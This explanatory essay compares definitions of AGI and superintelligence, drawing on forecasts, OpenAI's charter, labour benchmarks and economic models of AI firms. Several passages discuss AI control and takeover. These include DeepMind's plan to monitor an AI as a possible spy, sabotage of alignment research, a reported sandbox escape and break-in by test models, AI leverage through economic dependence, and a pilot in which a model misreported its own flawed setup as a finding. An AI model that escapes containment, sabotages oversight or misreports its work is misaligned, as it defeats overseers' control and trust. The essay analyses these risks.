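### Why DeepMind's safety plan assumes Exceptional AGI

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind intends to prevent AI from seriously harming humanity. The paper assumes systems at the level of Exceptional AGI, but only "for illustrative purposes", because different harms require different capabilities and so the dangers don't all begin at the same level. To decide whether a model needs safeguards against misuse, DeepMind would test it for specific dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, rather than for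 its percentile.

Shah and colleagues chose this level because of how they deal with uncertainty. Developers cannot wait for a catastrophe before taking precautions, but precautions against abilities nobody has yet seen rest on thin evidence and may turn out to be useless or harmful. Shah's team therefore works on risks from capabilities it can foresee and leaves the novel risks of superintelligence for later. This is safe only if AI does not jump from foreseeable capabilities straight to superintelligence. They argue that it probably won't if computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually, an assumption they call approximate continuity. Developers could then test their methods on intermediate systems first.

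Continuity in this sense does not guarantee much time. Suppose an AI's skill in some field rises at a steady rate on the normal curve and takes a year to get from the median professional to the Exceptional bar. The AI would pass the best person in a million about 13 months later. If AI also speeds up AI research, which Shah and colleagues consider plausible, the interval would be shorter. They would then have AI do more of the safety research, so that safety research keeps pace.

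Comparing an AI with its operators makes sense for the problem of supervision. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to become harder as the gap between the AI and its overseer widens, and give the example of a person trying to judge a move by AlphaGo. Their main remedy is to have AI help the overseer. Two copies of a model might each look for flaws in the other's answers and explain them to a human judge, who then need not spot every error unaided. Shah and colleagues think overseers have enough advantages to manage a system moderately stronger than themselves, though perhaps not a superintelligence. This approach is well suited to an Exceptional AGI, which would be better than nearly all of its overseers at nearly everything, but which a few human specialists in each field could still match.

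Shah and colleagues would also limit the AI's access and monitor it constantly, as if it were an employee who might be a spy, in case training fails to give it the right goals. They note that this works less well when the AI is helping to align its successor, because sabotage is hard to detect in original research.

In their plan, Shah and colleagues take Exceptional AGI from *Levels of AGI* but superintelligence from Bostrom, whom they read as describing general intelligence taken to an unimaginable degree. A system that narrowly beats the best human in every field is an ASI on the first scale but falls far short of superintelligence on the second. Their plan includes some superhuman abilities, so they presumably mean it to cover such a system. A percentile scale can't show how far above that system the plan still works, because the scale stops at 100.

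Percentiles also don't measure quantity, so an AI could surpass what humans accomplish without rising in percentile. Shah and colleagues note in a footnote that just automating existing human abilities and running them at much greater scale and speed could produce results qualitatively beyond what humans accomplish.

### Definitions with a margin over the best expert

To go beyond 100 per cent, a definition needs some way of measuring distance. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative forecast from the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, supplies one. Its lower milestone is top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which has to match the leading specialists in nearly every kind of cognitive work. An ASI has to exceed the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks. If $m$ is the skill of the median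 professional and $b$ that of the best human, the bar is

$$b + 2(b - m)$$

On the normal curve for a profession of a million people, $m$ is 0 and $b$ is about 4.9, so an ASI would be nearly 15 standard deviations above the average professional. No human population could contain such a person by chance, so the number is hard to interpret.

Chess ratings make the margin easier to grasp, because a difference in rating corresponds to an expected score. If the median professional is a grandmaster rated 2500 and the best human is Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882, the gap is 382 points. Superintelligent chess would then begin at 3646, twice that gap above Carlsen's peak. The grandmaster would score about 10 per cent against Carlsen, and Carlsen would score about 1 per cent against a machine rated 3646.

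Most skills have no such scale, and the bar depends on which scale we choose. Suppose the best engineer in a field produces ten times as much as the median engineer. An ASI then has to produce 28 times as much as the median engineer if we measure the gap as a difference in output, or 1,000 times as much if we measure it as a ratio. The definition allows either reading, but a system that barely passed the first bar would be far less formidable than one that passed the second.

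The model also has milestones for AI research alone. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can fully automate AI research and development, and matches the top human researcher in "research taste", meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. A superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the top researcher at the leading AI project by twice the gap between that person and the project's median researcher. The model simulates progress in AI research in some detail, then converts it into general ability by a method that AI Futures Project calls very rough. An AI could be superb at designing experiments but mediocre at negotiating a treaty, so the model's dates for TED-AI and ASI are less reliable than its dates for SAR.

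### The forecasts of November 2026

The group's forecasts have moved much earlier over the past year. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that SAR, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development substantially.

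The change was mainly due to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4 per cent, even in the most aggressive version of their model.

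They then kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate, and in these the median date for SAR was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. In the median matching simulation, AI's research taste had reached the level of a median researcher by September 2026. In the terms of *Levels of AGI*, that would make AI Competent at one of the skills that AI companies value most. The forecast implies that AI will improve from the median researcher's level to that of the best researcher in the world within about a year.

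In December 2025, Eli Lifland estimated a 30 per cent chance of reaching ASI within a year of fully automated coding and a 60 per cent chance within three years.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that the evidence points towards earlier dates but puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. A model that predicted the present so poorly is an unreliable guide to the next twelve months, and its dates could be too early or too late. Still, the forecast doesn't depend on one simulation, since most of the simpler methods also give dates in 2027.

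In results published in June, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median date of 2050 for its 90th-percentile AGI. TED-AI must match the top experts, which is a higher bar, yet Lifland and colleagues think it could well arrive more than 20 years sooner, so the different definitions cannot explain the gap. Some of the gap may reflect what people learned between June and November, but much of it must be real disagreement about how fast AI is improving. Sarma and colleagues' review of forecasts also found that people with similar training often reached very different conclusions from the same data.

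The comparison class also shifts within these forecasts. Lifland and colleagues describe TED-AI both as better than top experts at virtually all tasks and as able to automate all white-collar work, although most office jobs don't require the best person in the world. They describe SAR as the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. That compares a workforce of AIs with a human team, so a company could reach the milestone with copies that are individually weaker than the best researcher. Mowshowitz calls both SAR and TED-AI "superintelligence", though neither has to meet the margin that AI Futures Project sets for ASI.

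He does separate the arrival of a capability from what might follow it, including a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and a visible takeover by AI. He considers it unlikely but realistic that humanity could pass the point of no return in 2027. Lifland and colleagues worry mainly about what a SAR would build. They argue that people would be in an extremely bad position if a company used a SAR with the wrong goals to design its successors. For this danger to arise, the successors would have to become far more capable than the SAR, and people would have to fail to stop them in time. The SAR itself wouldn't have to be a match for humanity, or even for experts in fields other than AI research.

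## Compared with the paid workforce: OpenAI's "most economically valuable work"

OpenAI's charter has defined AGI since 2018 as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition has practical appeal because governments already record who does paid work and what they earn, and an employer can compare a machine with a worker without a theory of intelligence. But whether a given system counts as AGI can depend on several choices that the charter leaves open.

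### What the definition leaves open

The charter refers only to "humans". Even if that means people who do the job in question, the standard for surgery could be the median surgeon or the best one. An employer would compare the machine with whoever else they could hire, which suggests someone near the median.

"Most" could refer to tasks, hours or wages. Tasks are the hardest to count, since preparing a company's accounts could be one task or fifty. Counting hours gives a cleaner's day the same weight as a banker's, while counting wages gives the banker's day more. A count based on wages would also leave out unpaid work that has economic value, such as looking after one's own children.

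The charter also doesn't specify which year's jobs count. In 1800 most people worked on the land. Machines that nobody considers intelligent have since taken over nearly all of that work in rich countries, and people have moved on to other jobs. If the list of jobs keeps changing, an AI has to outperform people at whatever work they still do, which will tend to be the work that AI does badly.

Unlike *Levels of AGI*, the charter doesn't exclude physical work. Nursing, plumbing and construction are economically valuable, and an AI without a good robot can't do them.

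News reports have misstated the definition, making it either too strict or too loose. Fortune (2026) described AGI as a system that can do "all" economically valuable work, so failing at a single occupation would disqualify a system. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise, 2026) described AGI as surpassing humans "in many aspects", a standard that a pocket calculator arguably meets.

An invented economy of 100 workers, who all work the same hours, shows how much the choices matter. An AI outperforms every clerk and the median engineer, but not the best engineer, and it can't do care work at all.

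| Occupation | Workers | Pay per worker | Total pay | AI beats the median worker | AI beats the best worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care worker | 60 | $30,000 | $1.8 million | No | No |
| Clerk | 15 | $40,000 | $0.6 million | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer | 25 | $120,000 | $3.0 million | Yes | No |

The AI outperforms the median worker at 40 per cent of the work when we measure by hours, so it isn't AGI on that measure. It does qualify if we measure by pay, because the work it does better accounts for $3.6 million of the $5.4 million total, or 67 per cent. If we leave out physical work, it outperforms the median worker at everything. If we compare it with the best worker in each occupation, its share by pay falls to 11 per cent.

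Pay also changes once people start using the AI. Suppose employers give it all the clerical and engineering work, and competition cuts the price of that work to a tenth. The same amount of work now costs $360,000, while care work still costs $1.8 million, so the AI's share of the total falls from 67 per cent to 17 per cent and it no longer meets the definition. In practice people would buy more engineering at the lower price, so the fall would be smaller, but the problem remains for any definition that relies on current wages.

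Some writers make these choices explicitly. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asks whether an AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He notes that this excludes physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs, since using a computer is usually only part of a job. Even by this narrower standard, he judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 only "almost" AGI in November, because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

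### From the charter to the "AGI era"

In its charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project with good values comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Whether a rival meets that condition depends heavily on how OpenAI interprets its definition of AGI.

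For years, OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, its largest early backer, provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The software developer Willison (2026) collected the public statements about the deal in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The two companies needed a more concrete definition of AGI than the charter's. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum total profits that OpenAI owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

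This replaced the comparison with people with a test of profit, which is a poor guide to capability. If five companies had AIs that could do most of the world's work, competition might keep prices so low that none of them earned $100 billion. But a single company with a much weaker but very popular product might earn that much.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. The agreement changed who would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI, but apparently not the contractual definition, which the companies said in February 2026 remained the same.

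Two months later the question lost most of its financial importance. Under the amended agreement of 27 April, OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's licence, now non-exclusive, runs through 2032. Willison and The Verge, a technology news site, both concluded that the AGI clause was dead.

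The day before, OpenAI's chief executive had published a new statement of the company's aims, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). It mentions AGI twice, once in restating OpenAI's mission and once in passing, and doesn't define it. In August 2025, Altman had told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", according to the newsletter Tech Trenches. The 2018 charter is still on OpenAI's website, so the old definition stands, but OpenAI now makes little use of it.

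OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He told reporters that AGI had arrived in bits and pieces rather than in the single big moment he had once predicted. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that no contract depended on the term any more and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report that Siegler quotes.

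If Brockman is right, the charter's promise to help a rival that gets close to AGI first no longer applies, because no rival can now be first. OpenAI's GDPval test, which measures AI on economically valuable tasks, would be a natural place to start checking his claim against the charter. Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI published many other scores but left GDPval out of both the announcement and the technical report on Astra's safety. The omission is not evidence of how Astra performs on the test, and it might have done very well.

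### How AI does against working people

GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, tests AI on realistic tasks from 44 occupations. Hundreds of experts helped to write the tasks, and graders compare the AI's output with work by a professional in the field. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached parity with industry experts by February 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had probably passed them. Parity is roughly the Competent level in *Levels of AGI*. If we read the charter generously, as requiring AI to match a typical professional at self-contained desk work, AI was at the threshold in early 2026.

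The same article describes how Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tried to get AI agents to do three pieces of his own work. They failed all three. Claude Code rebuilt a website for an economic model, but the site gave wrong predictions, although it ran. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that still had so many small errors after about forty comments that Ho would rather have started again. ChatGPT's browser agent made up the footnotes when copying a finished article from Google Docs to the publishing site Substack, a tedious task that takes a person two hours. Ho thought that AI had an even chance of being able to rebuild the website by late 2027, copy the article by mid-2028 and write the article by about the end of 2028.

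GPT-5.2 also did badly on the Remote Labor Index, which uses 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. The AI gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the scores up to Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the later ones.

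| Model | Projects at least as good as the professional's |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% |

The best score has risen more than sixteenfold in just over a year. Some of the early rise came from a better setup rather than better models. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit that helped create the index, began having a second AI criticise each piece of work before submission, and gave the agents up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. But an employer would use a good setup too, so the higher scores are more relevant.

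AI still matches a freelancer on only 41.3 per cent of these projects, though at this rate it will soon do so on most of them. The sample leans towards visual and audio work, which is hard for current models. It also contains projects that a client could describe in a brief and hand over, so it is weak evidence about work that depends on months of conversation with colleagues.

Judging the results takes skill as well. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, which scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9 per cent, almost three times the human judges' figure. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom. It submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but the actual 3D model was a crude, misshapen block. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to spot this, and AI judges are weak at that. Longer projects were no harder for AI than short ones. AI could finish some digital art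 in minutes that would take a person hours, but it couldn't transcribe music that a skilled person could write down quickly.

Epoch AI has since turned Ho's experiment into a regular test. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compared AI with the organisation's own staff, using the standards they would apply to an employee's work. Six models attempted 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, but Hong and colleagues count that as failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In a pilot experiment, Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22 per cent of the runs produced none, then reported this as a discovery about the models it was testing.

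The November results for newer models were better but led to the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two are about level on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and prefer their own output to better work by people. But two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

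This last result is the clearest evidence that the choice of worker matters. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index differ in their tasks as well as their people, so we can't tell how much of the gap between their results comes from comparing AI with industry experts rather than freelancers. In the data-centre analysis, the work was the same, and AI met one human standard but not the other. A contractor usually works from written instructions, much as an AI does. An employee also knows what the organisation has tried before, what its readers care about and which findings are worth reporting. A definition of AGI that compares AI with contractors will therefore be met earlier than one that compares it with employees, even if both groups are equally clever.

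Epoch AI's test also has the problem of the changing list of jobs. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from their October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. Removing such tasks is sensible if the aim is to find out what AI still can't do, but if a test dropped every task AI had mastered, AI would keep failing it until no tasks were left.

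Under the charter's wording, then, Brockman's claim holds only if we choose a lenient comparison. Current AI very probably passes when compared with a typical professional on well-defined desk tasks. It is close to passing when compared with freelancers on whole projects, but it falls short of experienced employees, and it isn't close to passing if physical work counts in full.

### Economic value and power

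An argument from the charter's definition to takeover must assume that any AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work could take control from humanity. But wages measure what buyers will pay for, and buyers pay a great deal for orthodontics, tax advice and kitchen design, none of which would be much help in seizing power. Orthodontists usually earn far more than virologists, who know much more that would be useful to someone planning a pandemic.

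Pay also reflects what one more worker is worth to an employer, which can be very different from the damage that worker could do. A power grid control room operator may earn less than a successful estate agent. Some skills that matter for a takeover, such as stealing passwords or persuading officers to change sides, hardly appear in statistics on paid work.

The word "most" makes this worse. Soldiers are less than 1 per cent of the world's workers, so an AI could outperform people at 99 per cent of all work, measured by hours, and still be worse than people at fighting a war. The few jobs that people still did better might be the ones they needed to stop the AI.

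A model can also have dangerous capabilities without being able to do most paid work. On the Remote Labor Index, GPT-6 Astra matched professionals on only about a fifth of projects. Yet it was the first model that OpenAI placed in its "critical" category for cybersecurity, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. According to Axios, in July, before Astra's release, OpenAI models in testing escaped from a restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That was far from a takeover, but the models didn't need to be good at most jobs to break in.

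Different weights would bring the measure closer to power. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue against building a test around each industry's share of the economy. They cover only the fields where they expect AI to earn the most, including cybersecurity, biology, chip design and the improvement of AI itself, all of which would be useful to an AI seeking control. The best model scores 12 per cent. But Kan and colleagues chose the fields for revenue, and they deliberately leave out government, which matters a good deal for controlling a country.

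Broad economic ability is still some evidence of danger. An AI that can do most jobs has probably learned to plan, handle setbacks, use unfamiliar tools and negotiate, all of which are also useful in harmful projects. But this evidence is indirect, and developers can test for the dangerous skills directly.

### Power through dependence

Someone who thinks the definition does matter for takeover could reply that the AI wouldn't need to be good at fighting. If it ran most of the farms, power stations, banks and hospitals, people couldn't switch it off without going hungry, and it could refuse to work until they met its demands. On this view, the share of the economy is the right thing to measure because it shows how much people would lose if the AI stopped working.

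Workers do gain power when others depend on them. In 1974 British coal miners, about 1 per cent of the country's workforce, went on strike while the government was already limiting most businesses to three days of electricity a week. The prime minister, Edward Heath, called an election on the question of who governed Britain and lost his majority. The miners got a large pay rise but did not gain control of the government. They had far more influence than their share of wages would suggest, because everyone needed coal and few others could dig it. An AI that controlled one such bottleneck might have more leverage than one that did half of all office work.

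People who do most of the work have often had no power. In ancient Sparta the helots, an unfree population that greatly outnumbered the citizens, did nearly all the farming, and the Spartans used force to keep them working for centuries. The comparison with AI is limited, because the Spartans were better soldiers than the helots, while an AI workforce might run the army's logistics and the police's computers as well as the farms.

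The reply also needs several conditions that aren't in the charter's definition. The definition concerns what AI can do, but dependence requires that people put it in charge of essential work and lose the ability to take over again. A country that kept backup staff and manual controls would be much harder to threaten. The AIs would also have to act together. If hospitals used one company's model and power stations another's, one might do extra work to make up for a strike by the other. AI would also depend on people unless it could sustain itself without them mining the metals, repairing the cables and guarding the data centres.

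An AI workforce that ran most of the economy and obeyed the company that owned it would give that company enormous power. Altman warns of a future in which a handful of companies hold power by controlling superintelligence. People would still be in charge, so this would be an AI takeover only if the AI used its position for ends its owners did not choose.

An AI takeover could happen gradually, without a strike or an ultimatum. People might hand over one decision after another because AI decided better and at lower cost, and they might be happy with the results for years. This would become a takeover if they later wanted the decisions back, the AI refused, and nobody still knew how to run essential services.

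## Compared with teams and organisations

People do most paid work in organisations, but the comparisons so far set an AI against individual workers. A team can do things that none of its members could do alone, so an AI that beats every member may still lose to the team. Some groups do worse than their best member, however, so an AI may beat the group and still lose to that member.

### Why a group can beat its best member

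The simplest advantage of a group is that its members can work at the same time. If one person needs three months to type out an archive of old letters, sixty people can do it in a day or so. Genewein and colleagues think that collective intelligence in human organisations depends mainly on such parallel work and on specialisation, which brings together skills that no single person has.

Members of a group can also correct each other's mistakes. Suppose each person on a panel answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote will be right 78 per cent of the time with three people and 92 per cent with eleven. The gain disappears if everyone makes the same mistakes, as eleven copies of one AI model may well do.

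Groups have disadvantages too. Six people form 15 pairs who might need to talk to each other, twenty people form 190, and ten thousand form about 50 million. A hierarchy of managers reduces the number of conversations, but details get lost as they pass up and down it, and people look after their own careers as well as the organisation's aims. Some work also has to be done in sequence. If a tenth of a job must be done this way, no number of helpers can finish the job more than ten times as fast as one person.

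In some tasks, one excellent mind outperforms many good ones. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the top-rated chess player in the world, won a game against more than 50,000 people who chose their moves by vote. A team that included Kasparov could have played whatever he suggested, but only if the others had known to follow him.

### DeepMind's definition of superintelligence

Under Genewein and colleagues' definition, an ASI must do better in about a year than tens of thousands of experts could do in ten years with 2010 technology. If 20,000 experts each worked 2,000 hours a year for ten years, they would work 400 million hours. About 460 AI copies running around the clock at 100 times human speed could match those hours within the year, provided that they were as skilled as the experts and lost nothing through poor coordination.

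Genewein and colleagues define a group's performance as the best that people recruited from the whole human population could achieve, whether through one outstanding individual or a team of the ideal size. In chess, the yardstick is therefore the world champion rather than a committee. An AI that meets this standard also beats every individual, so it can't qualify just by beating a group that performs worse than its best member.

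The 2026 definition compares AI with groups of humans partly to avoid having to decide what counts as one AI. A single ASI might consist of millions of copies interacting with the world at once, and it is unclear whether that is an individual or a group. Under this definition the answer doesn't matter, because the AI has to outperform the human group either way.

The same paper uses "AGI" for a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, which leaves a very wide gap between its AGI and its ASI. A system that equalled human experts in every field without exceeding them would fall in that gap. Genewein and colleagues say this would arguably be a form of superintelligence too, but they don't give it a name.

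AI has already solved a few problems that whole research fields had not. Genewein and colleagues' examples include a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, and a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. Specialists had worked on both questions for well over a decade, but neither ever had tens of thousands of people working on it full-time. An ASI also has to be just as superior at virtually everything else, and current models still fall short of a single Epoch AI employee.

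Nobody can run the test as written, since it would mean finding 20,000 experts, taking away everything they have used since 2010 and waiting ten years. Past projects are a rough substitute. Boeing launched the 787 airliner in 2004 and delivered the first one in 2011, so by this standard an ASI should be able to produce something better in less than a year. That may be impossible even for a perfect designer, because somebody has to build the aircraft and fly it for many hours before passengers can board. Requiring tenfold speed makes sense for the thinking part of a project, but not for flight tests or medical trials that follow patients for five years.

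### The "human obsolescence" definition

Genewein and colleagues considered a different definition, in which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as with a large group of people. They call this "human obsolescence". Chess programs have probably reached this point. In the early 2000s a good player with a computer could beat the computer alone, but today a human partner adds little or nothing to the best programs.

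The bar would be higher, perhaps much higher, than in the definition they adopted. An AI could be far better than any group of experts working without AI, even humanity's best research field, and still do slightly better with a few people helping it.

They rejected this definition because it wrongly suggests that people would be obsolete. Even if people could add no useful thinking to an ASI's work, the ASI would still need people to use it for things that people find worthwhile. This is a good reason to change the name, but a weaker reason to drop the measure, which is only about whether human help improves the result. The measure also has a practical advantage, because researchers could give the same task to an AI alone and to the AI with a team of experts, without having to imagine a group working with the technology of 2010.

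### OpenAI's organisation stage

OpenAI also used organisations as a yardstick in a five-stage scale that it showed its employees in July 2024. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, lists the stages as chatbots, human-level problem solving, agents that can take actions, AI that can aid in invention and, at the top, AI that can do the work of an organisation. She notes that the scale mentions neither AGI nor ASI.

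The top stage is much vaguer than DeepMind's definition. Most companies in the United States have fewer than ten employees, so an AI that could run a bakery's accounts, orders and advertising while people did the baking might qualify. The AI also only has to do an organisation's work, not do it better or faster, so it could reach this stage and still be far less capable than a car manufacturer.

The AI systems of 2025 had difficulty running even small businesses. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) cites trials in which AI-run shops did worse over time unless they had a lot of supporting software. Current models are considerably better, but running a shop for a year still requires the kind of sustained judgement that Epoch AI found lacking.

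### Coders, writers and copies of an AI

Imas and colleagues built an economic model of how people and AIs combine into firms. In their main example, each worker has a skill at coding and a skill at writing. A coder has skills of (9, 1) and a writer has (1, 9). A firm needs both kinds of work, so its competence $L$ is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills, which is low if either skill is low:

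$$L = \frac{2}{1/\bar{y}_1 + 1/\bar{y}_2}$$

A coder working alone has a competence of $2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8$, and so does a writer. If they work together, their average skills are (5, 5) and their competence is 5, nearly three times as high. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence".

An AI with skills of (3, 3) has a competence of 3, so it beats the coder alone and the writer alone at the combined job, but it loses to the pair. Adding a second copy of the AI would leave competence at 3, because identical copies have the same weaknesses. AI models with different strengths could form a mosaic of their own.

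The result depends on the assumption that a weak skill limits performance on the whole job. If we used an ordinary average instead of the harmonic mean, the coder alone would have a competence of 5 and would beat the AI. The assumption is reasonable for a software product that is useless without instructions, but less so for written work in which a strong chapter can make up for a weak one.

Output also depends on the number of workers and on how well they coordinate. In the example, a firm with $m$ members and an average coordination of $c$ produces

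$$F = L \times m \times e^{1.75\,m/(1+m)} \times (1+m)^{c-1}$$

The exponential term is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly as a small team grows and then levels off. The last term combines what members gain by building on their colleagues' work with what they lose by splitting their attention among more people. Coders and writers have a coordination of 0.75. The table assumes the same for an AI with skills of (10, 10), which is better than every human at both tasks. We calculated the figures for the AI and for the pair with the paper's formula.

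| Who does the work | Competence | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| One coder | 1.8 | 4 |
| One coder and one writer | 5 | 24 |
| Three coders and three writers | 5 | 83 |
| One AI copy | 10 | 20 |
| Four AI copies | 10 | 108 |
| Six AI copies | 10 | 165 |

One copy of this AI easily beats any person working alone, but it loses narrowly to a pair and badly to a team of six. To match that team, a single copy would need a competence of about 41, more than four times the best human skill at either task. But six copies produce twice as much as six people, and four are enough to beat the human team. Whether the AI "outperforms the team" therefore depends on how many copies can take part, which most definitions don't specify.

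The number of copies matters for weaker AIs as well. Four copies of the AI with skills of (3, 3) would produce about 33, against 24 for the coder and writer. The AI produces less than the pair when the two sides are equal in number, but its owner can make more copies, whereas the supply of coders and writers is fixed.

The example also includes two coordinators, with skills of only (1, 1) but a coordination of 0.97. Alone, they would produce less than anyone else, so a test that scored people one at a time would rank them last. But adding them to six coders and six writers raises the group's total output from 165 to 182. That is about 8 units per coordinator, more than twice what a coder produces alone.

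### The coordination threshold

If coordination is below 1, output per worker rises at first and later falls as the firm grows. The best size is

$$m^* = \frac{1.75}{1-c} - 1$$

which is 6 at a coordination of 0.75, 34 at 0.95 and 174 at 0.99. Beyond that size, workers produce more if they split into separate firms. At exactly 1, output per worker keeps rising towards a ceiling. Above 1 it has no ceiling, so a larger firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one. Once a firm is large, doubling its size multiplies its total output by about 1.7 at a coordination of 0.75, by 2 at 1 and by slightly more than 2 at 1.05. Imas and colleagues call an AI above the threshold "supercooperative".

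Imas and colleagues give specific reasons why AI might cross a threshold that people do not. Human attention is limited, much of what people know is hard to put into words, and employees have interests of their own. Copies of one model can pass on their complete working state and pursue the same objective. But Imas and colleagues place current AI well below the threshold of 1, and they treat whether it will cross it as a question for experiments.

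The paper distinguishes four regimes by task skills and coordination. In its example, firms can sell their output in a very large market or a small one.

| Regime | Task skills | Coordination | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | At least the human average, but not above the best person at every task | At least the human average, but below 1 | All 14 people keep their jobs, but coders' and writers' pay falls by 30 per cent |
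| Supercompetent AI | Above every person at both tasks | At most 1 | AI firms still work best with about seven copies, and coordinators earn more than coders and writers |
| Supercooperative AI | Not above the best person at every task | Above 1 | One giant AI firm takes over the large market, and about half of the coordinators' work disappears |
| ASI | Above every person at both tasks | Above 1 and above every person | One giant AI firm takes over the large market, and both coordinators lose their jobs |

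Coders and writers keep their jobs in the small market even under ASI, because they are cheap enough to be worth hiring. Imas and colleagues stress that this holds only around the threshold of ASI and that they don't model what happens as AI improves further.

An AI can be better than everyone at everything in this model and still not be an ASI. With skills of (10, 10) and a coordination of 0.98, it would beat every coder, every writer and both coordinators at what each does best, yet its firms would work best with fewer than 90 copies. It outperforms 100 per cent of individuals, in the terms of *Levels of AGI*, but counts only as supercompetent in this model.

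Coordination matters more as jobs get larger. Suppose a firm has 10,000 people, half of them coders and half writers, who have to work as one organisation because the project cannot be split up. In the next table, we calculate how many AI copies would match their output.

| AI | Task skills | Coordination | Copies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than every person, coordinates like a coder | 10 | 0.75 | About 4,000 |
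| Better than every person, coordinates worse | 10 | 0.5 | About 250,000 |
| Average human competence, supercooperative | 1.7 | 1.05 | About 2,000 |

Imas and colleagues chose the formula for an example with 14 people and describe it as a little "ad hoc", so these numbers are not estimates for any real company. They do show that skill at individual tasks may be a poor guide to how well an AI can carry out large projects. The AI that needs the fewest copies is worse at coding than any coder and worse at writing than any writer. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point without a formula. They find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level AIs, each running much faster than a person, would amount to a superintelligence, the kind Bostrom calls collective.

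A small gain in coordination can also have a sudden effect. In one version of the example, people won't work for less than it costs to run an AI copy, and the AI has skills of (4, 4), below the competence of 5 that a mixed human team reaches. Once the AI's coordination rises past about 0.85, all-AI firms become cheaper than human ones, and all twelve coders and writers lose their jobs. In another version, AI gradually replaces people inside a mixed firm as its task skills improve. Imas and colleagues conclude that an improvement too small to show up on any benchmark could change an economy near such a tipping point. They want benchmarks to measure both how well one copy performs and how output grows with the number of copies.

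### Forecasting against individuals and teams

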